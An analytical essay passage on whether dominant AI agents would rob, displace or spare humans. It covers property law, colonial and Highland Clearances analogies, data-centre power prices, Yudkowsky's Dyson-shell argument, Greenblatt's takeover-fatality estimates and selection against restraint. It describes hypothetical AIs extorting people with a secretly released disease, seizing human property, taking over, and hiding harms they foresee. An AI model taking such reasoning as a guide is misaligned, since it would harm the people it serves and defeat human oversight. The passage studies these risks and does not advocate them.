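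But an AI could profit from crime without valuing it for its own sake. The critic imagined an AI that could double its wealth by secretly releasing a disease, with a 40 per cent chance of getting caught. If it starts with 100 and loses everything when caught, it can expect to end up with 0.6 × 200 = 120, which is more than it started with. Barnett had cited Fearon's argument that rational parties can usually find a deal better than war. The critic answered that the deal here would be extortion. People would have to pay the AI not to release the disease, and another AI could make the same threat the next day. An AI that planned to act secretly might not be able to bargain, since announcing the threat would reveal who was behind it.

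The critic also thought Barnett underestimated how much human law relies on people's wish to fit in, which AIs might not share. Barnett's point about incentives still holds where the authorities catch enough offenders. If the chance of getting caught rose from 40 to 60 per cent, the AI in the example could expect only 80 from breaking the law and would do better to obey it. A dominant group could defeat the authorities, so it would have no such reason to obey.

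Agents with property would have something to lose in a revolution, even if nobody could punish them. Guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that a revolution would threaten the whole system in which an AI had built up its assets and trading relationships. But the agents might avoid that loss by keeping the system and excluding people from it.

### Would robbing people make every agent less safe?

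Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues that it would be hard to exclude people from shared property and contract law without weakening everyone else's rights. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he quotes an example from an essay he wrote in 1994. Short people could try to kill all the tall people tonight, but they know blond people might be next, and nobody can tell where it would end. Workers could also rob or kill retirees to save the cost of supporting them, but they don't. Hanson thinks this is partly because organising one such attack would make the next one easier, so everyone would have more to fear.

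Hanson applies this to a future in which robots can do far more than people. *Prefer Law To Values* compares people in that future to retirees choosing a country to live in, who have few skills to sell and mostly need neighbours who respect property. Hanson thinks people could live comfortably on their savings, whatever the robots valued, if the robots used the same law with people as among themselves. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he argues that even modest savings could support many descendants if property rights stayed secure.

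A simple calculation shows when the fear of setting a precedent would be enough. Suppose ten equally strong agents hold 99 units of wealth each and people hold 10. If the agents rob people and share the proceeds equally, each will have 100. But if the robbery adds a 2 per cent chance that an agent will later lose everything in the same way, each can expect only 98 and would have done better to leave people alone. Now suppose the agents hold 50 each and people hold 500. Robbery doubles each agent's wealth, and even with a 40 per cent chance of losing everything later, each can expect 60 instead of 50. If fighting costs nothing and trade with people is worth nothing,

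*highest added risk worth accepting = people's share of all wealth.*

This protection is therefore weakest when people own nearly everything, as they do now, and becomes stronger once the agents are rich and people's property is a small part of the total.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* gives a second reason why agents might uphold the law, even if they don't care about people. It argues that law works because a large majority has committed to defending whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit most of that majority first. Each new recruit might report the plot, and others are more likely to discover a larger plot.

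Hanson's argument depends on the agents having separate interests. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* acknowledges that a party stronger than everyone else combined doesn't need the law. If a dominant group consists of copies that share the same goals and pool their resources, no copy has to fear becoming the next victim, and none needs to recruit conspirators. Hanson's argument therefore applies only to a dominant group whose members hold property separately and could turn on each other. A commenter on *Prefer Law To Values* made the related point that Hanson's law would need some way to stop power from becoming concentrated.

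The comparison with retirees is also weaker than it looks. Workers expect to grow old, so those who support robbing retirees help create a danger they will almost certainly face themselves, whereas an AI agent will never become human. Most people also have retired parents or friends. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* points out that the safety of such groups is poor evidence for the power of law, because sympathy could explain it just as well. It suggests looking instead at people whom others would be happy to rob, such as hated minorities, and tentatively concludes that they fare badly but better than they would without law.

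### Can a club of strong parties rob outsiders safely?

Europe's colonial powers respected one another's claims in Africa while disregarding those of most Africans. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where no African kingdom was represented, they agreed that a state taking possession of new territory on the African coast should notify the others so that they could object. Over the next fifteen years, Britain, France, Germany and Portugal settled many of their borders by treaty, often across land that none of them yet controlled. Britain and France came close to war in 1898 over Fashoda, on the upper Nile, but France withdrew and they divided the region the following year.

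The courts drew the distinction just as sharply. In 1918 the Privy Council in London, the highest court for Britain's colonies, decided who owned the land in Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, that had not yet been sold or granted to settlers. It ruled for the Crown over the company that had governed the colony, but held that the company could recover its administrative losses. It rejected the claim made on behalf of the Africans who lived there, reasoning that conquest and settlement had displaced whatever rights they once had. The ruling gave British investors little reason to fear for their own property.

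In Hanson's defence, the club did not last. After the First World War, the victors divided Germany's colonies among themselves. But Germany lost them because it had lost a war in Europe, and there is little sign that taking African land had made that defeat more likely. The writer Aimé Césaire argued in 1950 that Nazism used methods on Europeans that Europe had already used in its colonies. If he was right, the precedent did turn out to be dangerous for Europeans, but the colonisers did not foresee the danger in time for it to protect anyone in Africa.

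Ethiopia showed that an outsider could win recognition by force. Its army defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896, and Italy then recognised its independence. Britain and France negotiated borders with its emperor soon afterwards. Ethiopia joined the League of Nations in 1923, which gave it the same legal protection as the other members, but Italy invaded again in 1935. The League imposed sanctions that left out oil and lifted them after Italy had won. This suggests that even a formal member may get little help if the strongest members would rather avoid the burden of defending it.

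A dominant group of AI agents could follow the colonial powers' example. Its members could keep registers of one another's land and chips, settle disputes in their own courts and treat everything humans owned as free to take. The colonial powers were rivals with separate armies, so this could happen even if the group were divided in the way Hanson's argument requires.

### What would make the line hard to draw?

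Agents can rob people without making one another fear being next only if everyone can see where the robbery will stop. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns that an obvious boundary would also help them organise, because each could guess, without discussion, which side the others would join. The difference between people and software is about as obvious as a boundary can be, and separate laws or courts for the two would make it even clearer.

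The boundary between humans and AIs would be less clear if many beings fell between them, such as people with computers in their brains or software copies of human minds. An agent might then wonder whether some of its own partners would later be counted as human. Hanson also expects people to be safer if they live, work and trade with robots through the same institutions. They would hear about a plot early and could retaliate or suggest a different victim, and losing them would hurt the robots they dealt with.

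These ties protect people only if the agents who would suffer from a robbery can prevent it. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the property of rich merchants of Jewish descent. Foreigners who had lent money to an arrested merchant could not get it back, so they became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant. The robbery damaged the whole country's trade, as Hanson's argument predicts. But the Inquisition kept the property while others bore most of the losses, and the king and nobility could do little to stop the seizures.

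An agent's reason to protect a human also depends on the kind of economic tie between them. Suppose a farmer owes an agent 40 and the farm is worth 100. The agent would lose the 40 it is owed if other agents took the farm, but it would gain a net 60 by taking the farm itself. A share in a business that needs the farmer's skill would give the agent a better reason to protect the farmer, as long as no machine could do the farmer's job.

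Salib and Goldstein propose restrictions on copying, privacy and self-improvement that would apply only to AIs. These would help people keep control while they could still enforce the law, but they would also write a distinction between people and AIs into the law. Agents that later became dominant could use that distinction to decide whose property to respect. Hanson would avoid this danger by integrating AIs as fully as possible, but agents free to copy and improve themselves might become dominant sooner.

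## Can people be displaced without anyone deciding to take from them?

AI agents could obey property law and still leave people without food or power. A court that stops agents from seizing a farm won't stop the farm's owner from renting it to the highest bidder, and it may do little about a factory that uses up the water the farm depends on.

Suppose a family rents a field and waters it from a stream. AI agents could send robots to drive the family out, which would be expropriation. They could offer the landlord five times the rent, and the family would have to leave when the lease ended. Or they could build a chip factory upstream that took most of the water, and the family's crops would fail. The last two cases are displacement, because the agents could cause them without considering the family at all.

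To tell which of these was happening, an observer could check whether the agents had paid an owner who was free to refuse. When agents outbid people, they sign contracts, and rents and food prices rise faster than wages. The observer could also ask whether the agents would still get what they wanted if the family lost nothing. Robots that seize the field need the family gone, but the factory would run just as well if the family found another stream. Records can mislead, though, because they would show only a factory and a sale even if the agents had dried up the stream to buy the field cheaply.

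### Who gains when the agents bid up prices?

Suppose it takes an acre to feed one person for a year, and an acre rents for 10. The agents want land for solar panels and start offering 40. Three people each earn 15 a year from work, but they own different amounts of land:

| | Acres owned | Money left after food, at a rent of 10 | Money left after food, at a rent of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner | 3 | 35 | 95 |
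| Smallholder | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Labourer | 0 | 5 | −25 |

The landowner gains 60, the smallholder is no better or worse off, and the labourer can no longer afford to eat. In general,

*gain from a price rise = rise in price × (amount owned − amount used).*

Likewise, people who own a power station, or shares in one, gain when agents buy more electricity, while households that only use it lose. The labourer's wage might also rise, but no higher than the cost of having an AI do the same work.

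In this example the landowner could give the labourer 30 and still be 30 better off than before. A tax on landowners' gains could feed everyone else, as long as people still own the land, the agents pay them for it, and a government can collect the tax.

Selling is risky even at a good price. If the smallholder sells the acre for 400, which is ten years' rent, and rents then rise to 100, the money will buy only four years of food. The sale also ends the owner's income from the land and removes the reason for peace that Salib and Goldstein see in trading resources.

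In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. Salib and Goldstein pointed to their analysis of whether AIs would have a lasting interest in trading with people. But people could sell the agents all their land and still trade with them by working for them. Leasing the land instead would let owners benefit from later rises in rent, but only if the agents kept paying for land they already occupied.

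### What happened in the Scottish Highlands?

During the Highland Clearances of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, landlords removed many thousands of tenants, often to make room for sheep. Sheep farmers could pay far more rent for a valley than the families who grew oats and grazed cattle there. Most small tenants had no long lease, so the law gave them little protection.

Suppose twenty families each paid their landlord £2 a year in rent, and a sheep farmer offered £150 a year for the whole valley. The landlord would gain £110 a year, the farmer would expect a profit, and the mills would get more wool. To match that offer and stay, each family would have to pay £7.50 a year instead of £2.

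Between 1807 and 1821, the Countess of Sutherland and her husband, Lord Stafford, moved thousands of people from inland valleys to small plots on the coast, where they expected many of them to take up fishing. The couple did not think they were robbing anyone. They legally owned the land and were letting it to tenants who would pay more. But many Highlanders believed that families who had lived on a clan's land for generations had a right to stay there, and by that custom the landlords were taking the land from them.

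Force backed the Highland Clearances. When people in Ross-shire drove the sheep off in 1792, the authorities sent soldiers. Patrick Sellar, who worked for the Sutherland estate, cleared part of Strathnaver in 1814 for a sheep farm he had leased himself, and his men burned houses. A jury acquitted him of culpable homicide, the Scottish equivalent of manslaughter.

Landlords on the west coast wanted to keep their tenants while the tenants' work was profitable. The tenants gathered and burned seaweed to make kelp, an ingredient of soap and glass, and the landlords supported an 1803 law that made emigration more expensive. After the price of kelp collapsed, some landlords paid for their tenants' passage to Canada. Sheep and kelp don't explain every departure, since the population had also been growing and harvests sometimes failed.

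In 1886 Parliament gave crofters, the small tenants who remained, the right to stay on their land at a rent set by a commission. Sheep farmers could no longer outbid them. The law worked because Parliament was stronger than the landlords, but it came too late for the families who had left.

### Are data centres raising household electricity bills?

Data centres already compete with households for power, though on a much smaller scale. Tom's Guide's *AI data centers are hiking electric bills for millions* reports that they used about 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023, and that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects them to use between 6.7 and 12 per cent by 2028. Because ordinary companies run these data centres, this competition is evidence about outbidding, but not about what a dominant group would choose to do.

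The pressure is clearest at PJM, which manages the grid for 67 million people in the eastern United States. PJM holds auctions to set what power stations are paid to be available when demand peaks. The price of a megawatt of capacity rose from $29 a day for 2024–25 to $270 a day the following year, according to *How data center demand is reshaping electricity costs across the US*, an article by an energy supplier published by Boston 25 News. PJM's independent monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the costs from the last four auctions to data centres. That is about $110 a year for each person PJM serves, although businesses pay part of it.

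*Pennsylvania's Largest Utility Company Raising Prices Due to Data Centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the utility PECO announced an increase of about $8.91 a month for a household using 700 kilowatt-hours. PECO said that demand was outpacing supply and that power stations were closing, while PJM blamed data centres for most of the new demand. A chart from Penn State shows that the cost of energy rose more than the cost of capacity between early 2025 and mid-2026. Data centres could still have contributed to the rise in energy costs, because extra demand also forces grids to run more expensive power stations.

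Researchers at Cornell University estimated that households on four large American grids caused just under $3.5 billion of the spending on new power lines in 2025 but received bills for more than $16 billion, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income*. Data centres caused $8.25 billion and paid about $3 billion. This happened mainly because the formulas for dividing costs used past use, not new demand. Even if households covered the data centres' whole shortfall, that would account for less than half of the households' excess, so households must also have covered costs that other customers caused.

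In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026), Watten, Bistline and Blanford reach the opposite conclusion for an earlier period, estimating that growth in data centres lowered average household electricity prices by roughly 6 per cent between 2019 and 2024. They attribute this to the grid's large fixed costs, which are spread over more electricity as demand grows. If a grid costs $100 million a year to maintain and customers use a billion kilowatt-hours, each kilowatt-hour has to cover 10 cents. A data centre that used another 250 million kilowatt-hours would reduce that to 8 cents. But if it needed new lines costing another $50 million a year, each kilowatt-hour would have to cover 12 cents.

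Companies might build data centres where power is already cheap, which would make the data centres look harmless. To allow for this, Watten and colleagues used a 1947 plan for American motorways. Companies later laid fibre-optic cables along the motorways, which attracted data centres, and an old road plan should have little direct effect on today's electricity prices. The method only works if motorways didn't affect those prices in other ways, such as by attracting factories. The study also comes from the Electric Power Research Institute, which electricity companies largely fund.

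A preliminary study from Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania estimates that from 2020 to 2025 data centers added only $1.70 a month to the power bill of a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours, according to Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*. That is about 4 per cent of the rise in household prices, compared with 15 per cent of the rise in industrial prices.

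The studies disagree less than they seem to, because much of the pressure on electricity prices came after 2024. Watten and colleagues cite Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, as a place where prices had risen more slowly than average. Fortune (2026) reports that household prices there have since risen by more than 13 per cent in a year. Other causes can matter more than data centres. In California, wildfires were the main reason average prices rose by 40 per cent between 2019 and 2024.

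Whether households lose depends largely on how easily suppliers can expand. After capacity prices reached a record in the Midwest, companies offered more power and the average price for the next year fell by more than 40 per cent. PJM, however, still failed to secure as much capacity as it wanted in its latest auction. Watten adds that households could lose if the AI boom disappoints, because they would have to help pay for power stations that nobody needed. These price increases are not close to driving most households off the grid, but the supply of land can't expand as the supply of power can if agents start outbidding people for farms.

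### How much harm can side effects do?

Farmers rarely set out to wipe out a bird species, but farming threatens more species than hunting does. BirdLife International reported in *State of the World's Birds* (2018) that farming threatened 74 per cent of bird species at risk of extinction, while hunting and trapping threatened 35 per cent, with many species facing both.

In a broader count, deliberate taking is the most common threat. In *The ravages of guns, nets and bulldozers* (2016), Maxwell and colleagues examined 8,688 threatened or near-threatened species of animals and plants. Overexploitation, which includes hunting, fishing and logging, affected 72 per cent of them, and agriculture affected 62 per cent. But loggers also destroy the habitat of species they have no interest in, so part of the 72 per cent is a side effect. Both counts show how many species each activity threatens,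 not how much of the decline it caused.

AI agents could make the Earth less habitable just by using a lot of energy, because almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Humanity uses roughly 20 trillion watts. If the agents used a hundred times as much, from fusion reactors for example, they would add about 4 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has about the same effect, and climate scientists expect that to warm the planet by around 3°C. If the agents started at humanity's present level and doubled their energy use every three years, they would reach a hundred times that level in about 20 years, and rivalry between them might shorten that. Solar panels would add less heat, since the ground would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway.

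### Could people pay the agents to be careful?

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that people who suffer from a neighbour's activity can sometimes pay the neighbour to change it. Suppose fumes from the agents' factory do 50 of damage to people nearby, and a filter would cost 30. If the law makes the agents pay for the damage, they will buy the filter. If the law lets them pollute, people can offer them 40 to fit one, and each side ends up 10 better off. The agents fit the filter either way, as long as the two sides can bargain easily and know who has which rights, but people have to pay the 40 only if the law allows the pollution.

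Thompson applies this to his superintelligence, which pollutes but needs nothing from people. He suggests that people might bribe it to do less damage if agreeing on the terms and enforcing them cost little enough. He adds that the greater the harm, the more reason people have to find a way to pay.

It isn't clear what they would pay with. A bribe would have to contain something the AI wanted without needing. If people had such a thing, a dominant group might take it instead. Nor does greater harm give people more to offer. If the fumes did 500 of damage and the filter cost 300, but everything people could offer was worth only 100 to the agents, the agents would go on polluting. People can buy restraint only if

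*what they can offer the agents ≥ agents' cost of restraint + agents' cost of bargaining.*

The Highland tenants had the same difficulty. A family might have refused £7.50 a year to leave its home and still been unable to pay £7.50 a year to stay. When pollution affects millions of people, each person also has a reason to let the others pay.

People can't pay to prevent a harm they haven't noticed. Manufacturers began selling chlorofluorocarbons for refrigerators around 1930, but nobody knew there was anything to bargain about until 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer.

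Even when people notice a harm, they may not know who is causing it. ConsumerAffairs' *Large data centers used nearly 2% of U.S. electricity, Harvard-led study estimates* describes a study of 403 large American data centres, which got about 54 per cent of their power from fossil fuels. People downwind of a power station may breathe its fumes without knowing that a distant data centre uses the electricity, and the researchers have not yet studied the health effects. AI agents might understand such effects long before people did, but might not tell anyone.

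### Does it matter whether the agents meant to?

People can try to deter a thief with punishment, or offer trade worth more than the loot. These methods prevent harm done as a side effect only if someone ties the penalty or payment to that harm, for example with a tax on water or a ban on building upstream. Dominant agents could ignore either one. People would then depend on whether the agents respected prices and ownership, followed rules of their own, or cared about what happened to people.

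Mistaking one kind of loss for another could lead people to overreact or to act too late. If they treated a dry stream as an act of war, they might start a fight that a cheap pipe would have prevented. They might also assume that steady land purchases were harmless because every seller had agreed, and do nothing until most of the land was gone.

There is a good case that an agent which knows it will ruin people and goes ahead anyway is taking from them, even if that was not its aim. The US Supreme Court accepted something similar in *United States v. Causby* (1946). Military aircraft had flown so low over a North Carolina farm that about 150 frightened chickens flew into walls and died. The government had no use for the farm, but the Court ruled that the flights amounted to taking property and that the owners deserved compensation. Thompson likewise compares pollution to stealing, because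 the polluter lowers the value of what people own without paying them. A superintelligence would foresee most of the harm it did, so it could seldom claim that it didn't know.

That is persuasive about blame, but the agents' aim still affects what would make them stop. The military could have spared the chickens by using another flight path, if one was available at little extra cost. A different route would not satisfy agents that wanted the farm's land.

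## Would people be left alone if sparing them cost almost nothing?

AI agents could avoid most of the harm they might do to people by working somewhere else. In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (AXRP, 2025), Salib describes, but does not predict, an outcome in which people and misaligned AIs ignore each other. People carry on with their lives while the AIs gather resources elsewhere, for example from Jupiter. Those who do expect this outcome point to the size of the solar system. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so agents that could use the rest would seem not to need the Earth.

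### How does the Earth's sunlight come to cost $77?

Yudkowsky accepts that the Earth is a tiny part of the solar system but denies that this makes it safe. He imagines agents building a Dyson shell, a structure around the Sun that captures all its light. The Earth would freeze unless they left a gap. By the time sunlight reaches the Earth's distance from the Sun, *d*, it has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². The Earth, with radius *r*, blocks a disc of area π*r*², so

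*Earth's share of sunlight = πr² ÷ 4πd² = (r ÷ 2d)².*

The Earth has a radius of 6,400 kilometres and is 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same share of $170 billion, Yudkowsky's figure for the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, is $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but his wealth alone won't make him do it. Likewise, Yudkowsky argues, agents with no wish to keep the Earth alive would not give up even this tiny share of sunlight for it.

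As with farmland, trade would protect this sunlight only if people's work were worth more to the agents than the light. Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares adds in *But why would the AI kill us?* that agents can use both the Sun and the Earth. However much energy there is elsewhere, they gain from taking the Earth's if it is worth more to them than the resources needed to collect it.

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity. He also has a good reason to refuse strangers, because giving everyone alive $77 would cost over $600 billion, more than three times his fortune, while agents would have only one Earth to spare. Yudkowsky answers that if Arnault spent $77 at a time on random things, he would run out of money before he had paid for three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that. The Earth would therefore have to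 matter to the agents in some way for them to spare it.

In the same follow-up, Yudkowsky explained that he was disputing only the argument that the solar system's size would keep people safe from agents that don't care about them. Whether developers could make agents care is a separate question. If they could, he said, the solar system wouldn't need to be large. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all humans need about 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

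Growing people's food takes far more sunlight than that. Crops that turn 1 per cent of sunlight into food would need 80,000 gigawatts, and crops that turn 0.3 per cent into food, as a good maize field does, would need nearly 270,000. That is less than 0.2 per cent of the Earth's sunlight, but the fields also depend on the rest for warmth and rain. To keep people alive on much less than $77 worth of light, agents would have to move them into shelters or find another way to feed and warm them.

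### Would a slight regard for people be enough?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares that when sparing people takes so few resources, agents need to care about them only slightly to do it. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guesses that killing people would increase the agents' resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. He argues that most societies would pay more than that for many purposes, including protecting nature and treating fictional characters well. Since an AI's preferences will probably be a jumble too, he sees no good reason to be confident that it would lack any such concern for people.

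Ryan Greenblatt gives rough estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If misaligned AIs seized power, he thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that they would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone else would reward them. He gives a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough. That leaves about a 70 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.8) that the motive exists and is sufficient.

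Even so, Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die after such a takeover and puts the chance of extinction at about one in four. A slight regard for people would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover itself, because killing people might help it succeed. He calls his notes speculative. A reader who followed the same reasoning gave at most a 15 per cent chance that the AIs would care even a little, and neither of them based their estimates on measurements.

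Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI could care slightly about people in many ways, few of which would give people a good future. An AI that wanted to preserve people might edit them to suit its own tastes, much as human conservationists might remove child-killing mosquitoes from nature if they could. An AI might also grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or decide that all animals count almost equally and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals.

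This is a better argument against people flourishing than against people surviving, since several of their examples leave people alive. But if sparing people takes few resources, even a slight preference against sparing them could be fatal. Christiano accepts this, and mentions agents that might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

### Might agents spare people to be on the safe side?

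AI agents that cared nothing for people might still spare them if the agents thought they might be in a simulation whose creators would reward them for it. David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, suggests how people could give them reason to think so. If people manage to build AI that shares their goals and go on to settle many worlds, they could run convincing simulations of civilisations about to build AGI. The simulators would give ten real planets to any simulated AI that took over but left its humans in peace, while one that harmed its humans could expect at best a server to run on.

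An AI that took over the real Earth would then have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations. Let *p* be the chance that it is. Sparing people costs it one planet if its world is real and earns it ten if its world is simulated, so it should spare them if

*10 × p > 1 × (1 − p).*

This holds when *p* is above one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. Matolcsi would require the AI to commit to sparing people before it became clever enough to find out where it was.

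Soares had argued in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that an AI makes a deal only if it ends up with more of what it wants, not out of general goodwill. Matolcsi agrees, which is why his simulators reward the AI. In comments that Matolcsi quotes, Soares doubts that successful humans would want to use their planets this way. He also suggests that success might be so unlikely that they could not offer enough. If it depended on 75 coin tosses all landing the right way, the odds would be about one in 40 billion trillion. Matolcsi sees no reason to think the chance is nearly that small, and promises to contribute to the rewards himself if he lives to see humans succeed.

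A harder problem is that other simulators might reward something else. If the AI thought it equally likely that a simulator would give it the same reward for ruining Earth, the two incentives would cancel out. Matolcsi thinks the most obvious candidates for running the simulations are humans who had solved the alignment problem, but nobody knows how to estimate *p* well enough to tell whether it exceeds 9 per cent.

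Agents might also keep people alive in case they have some use for them later. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay compares humanity to an inherited work of art that costs a dollar a year to store and that someone, such as an alien civilisation, might one day buy. But the agents could sell copies of people without keeping the people alive. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would record people's brains and sell the recordings to aliens, and the recordings, unlike living people, would not need farms or sunlight.

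The same reader thinks that sparing people would show other superintelligences that the agents are loyal to those who helped them. Soares compares a party that cooperates no matter what to a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. He doubts that many others would refuse to deal with an agent because it had taken advantage of such a party. He expects them to care more about how it treated parties that could retaliate.

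### Could one willing agent pay for everyone?

The more agents there are with different goals, the more likely at least one of them will want to keep people alive. Greenblatt makes a similar point about all the parties that might trade with the agents, and says that even a tiny fraction of them could be enough. If each of 20 agents independently had a 10 per cent chance of caring enough to keep people alive, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. If the agents were copies with the same goals, the chance would be only 10 per cent.

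But the other agents also have to leave the Earth alone. If each of the 20 independently had a 10 per cent chance of trying to take the Earth's sunlight, there would be the same 88 per cent chance that at least one would try. In the discussion of Soares's essay, one reader imagines the AIs dividing the universe among themselves and forgetting to include humanity.

The willing agent would therefore need to defend the Earth or buy out the others. If it owned a twentieth of the Sun's output, paying for the whole gap in the shell would take about 9 billionths of its income. Variety among the agents helps people if the agents respect one another's claims and the generous ones can keep up with their rivals.

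### When is the Earth cheap to spare?

The $77 figure applies to agents that have already surrounded the Sun. At the beginning, nearly all the power stations, chip factories and rockets they could use are on Earth. Suppose their industry in space starts at 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's and doubles every year, while the Earth's stays the same. Doing without the Earth would mean giving up 99 per cent of all industry at the start, 44 per cent after seven years and 0.01 per cent after 20. The Earth's share would take about 38 years to fall to the share in Yudkowsky's calculation. Agents that would readily spare people by then might care far too little about them to do so in the first year.

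Agents that expect to last for billions of years might accept a poor start, so they would care about how much sparing people would delay everything else. The fastest way to build might ruin the climate, and Christiano considers this a more important danger than the Dyson shell. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably slow the agents' expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year.

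Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord of what a year's delay would cost agents that want to settle as much of the universe as possible. Because the universe is expanding, about three galaxies would move permanently out of reach, one part in five billion of everything the agents could have had. If alien civilisations were expanding towards them, Matolcsi estimates the loss at up to one part in 100 million. For comparison with Arnault's $77:

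| Delay | Share of value lost | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One month, discount factor of 1 | 1 in 60 billion | $3 |
| One year, discount factor of 1 | 1 in 5 billion | $34 |
| One year, discount factor of 1, with aliens expanding | up to 1 in 100 million | $1,700 |
| One month, discount factor of 0.9 a year | 0.9% | $1.5 billion |

In the last row, waiting a month makes everything the agents will ever get worth slightly less to them. They would lose less than one part in a million of that value only if their yearly discount factor were above 0.99998. The very low estimates of what agents would give up to spare people therefore hold only for agents that hardly care when they get what they want. Greenblatt accepts that impatient agents might not spare people, but notes that they would also have less reason to seize power and more reason to accept a deal from humans.

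Agents might lose little by waiting if they had other things to do first. Matolcsi suggests that a sensible AI would think for a long time before sending out spacecraft it might lose control of, and could build its industry on Mars in the meantime. This depends on the AI feeling secure enough to wait. Christiano warns that if several AIs were at war, getting ahead by a few days could win one of them a much larger share of everything.

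Guarding people might also take a lot of resources. Soares points out that a humanity that had built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing people might be easier than watching them all. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that several AI guards for each person would use little energy compared with people's bodies. His reply is more convincing if the agents have plenty of chips than if they have only just taken over.

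### Would people keep what they own?

Agents could spare everyone's life and still take everything people have. Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the agents could eventually reach. Keeping people alive in shelters while industry destroyed the oceans and wildlife would take less, and keeping them only as software copies of their brains might take about a trillionth. If the agents wanted nothing more for people than that they exist, they would have no reason to choose any option but the one that used the fewest resources.

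In the discussion of Greenblatt's notes, one reader gave an example of how an agent could care about people's lives but not their property. Suppose an AI counts killing one person as a loss of 1, using a star for its own purposes as a gain of 1,000, and letting people use that star as a gain of 10. It would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people, but it would never give people a star to use. The reader thought such preferences very unlikely.

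*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives a more hopeful account of how people would live. It argues that a superintelligence that decided to keep humanity would have no reason to do it badly, so people could live as well as their resources allowed. But the superintelligence would decide how much they got.

People might fight to keep their homes and land. *John Clark Levin's Shortform* argues against Greenblatt that people would resist rather than let industry kill them as a side effect, and so expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. If this is right, agents that wanted the Earth's factories early on would also have to consider their losses in a war, which a slight regard for people might not outweigh. They could avoid a war by renting the factories and paying people generously once their industry in space had grown. By then the payment would cost them almost nothing, but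 people would have no way to make them pay.

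## Does competition push agents to claim what people hold?

Agents that leave land and energy to people have less to build with than agents that use everything. If both kinds invest what they have, the unrestrained ones grow faster, and restraint becomes rare even if most agents start with it. This can happen without any agent changing its goals or wishing people harm.

Suppose restrained agents leave a fraction *e* of their resources to people and invest the rest, while unrestrained agents invest everything. Invested resources grow at rate *g*, so the unrestrained agents grow at rate *g* and the restrained ones at only (1 − *e*) × *g*. The restrained agents' size relative to their rivals then halves every

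*ln 2 ÷ (e × g) years,*

where ln 2 is about 0.69.

| Share left to people | Growth rate *g* | Years for relative size to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 28 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 139 |
| Earth's share of sunlight | 0.1 | about 15 billion |

A growth rate of 0.5 means resources grow by about 65 per cent a year with compounding. In the first row, restrained agents that started with 90 per cent of everything would hold half after 15 years and a tenth after 29. In the last row, they would need longer than the present age of the universe to fall behind by half. Selection against agents that spare people therefore goes from strong to negligible as the Earth shrinks from most of the economy to a tiny part of it.

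The formula assumes that agents never change type, that none of them robs or punishes another, and that *e* stays the same as the economy grows. It also assumes that agents gain nothing from the resources they leave to people. If human work were worth more to the agents than the resources that support it, agents that traded with people would outgrow agents that displaced them.

The restrained agents' relative size can shrink without hurting anyone. In the first row, they still double in size every two years, and so does the amount they leave to people. People lose out if the agents compete for something that can't grow, such as land, or if the larger agents can rob the smaller ones.

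### What does selection need?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) of the Center for AI Safety applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution to AIs. Individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks thinks AIs will easily meet all three. He expects companies and armies to want different kinds of AI, developers to build new systems from old ones, and the more useful systems to spread. Exact copying isn't necessary, because AIs can pass on traits when others imitate them.

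For selection against restraint, the faster spread has to come from using more resources. Hendrycks also cites a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher, that a population adapts faster the more its members vary. In the model above, this becomes

*yearly fall in the average share left to people = g × variance of that share.*

The variance measures how much the agents differ in the share they leave to people. If agents that leave 30 per cent and agents that leave nothing each hold half of all resources, the variance is 0.0225. With *g* at 0.5, the average share left to people starts at 15 per cent and at first falls by about 1.1 percentage points a year. If the agents that leave 30 per cent hold 99 per cent of resources, the average at first falls by less than 0.05 points a year. If all the agents are copies with the same goals, it doesn't fall.

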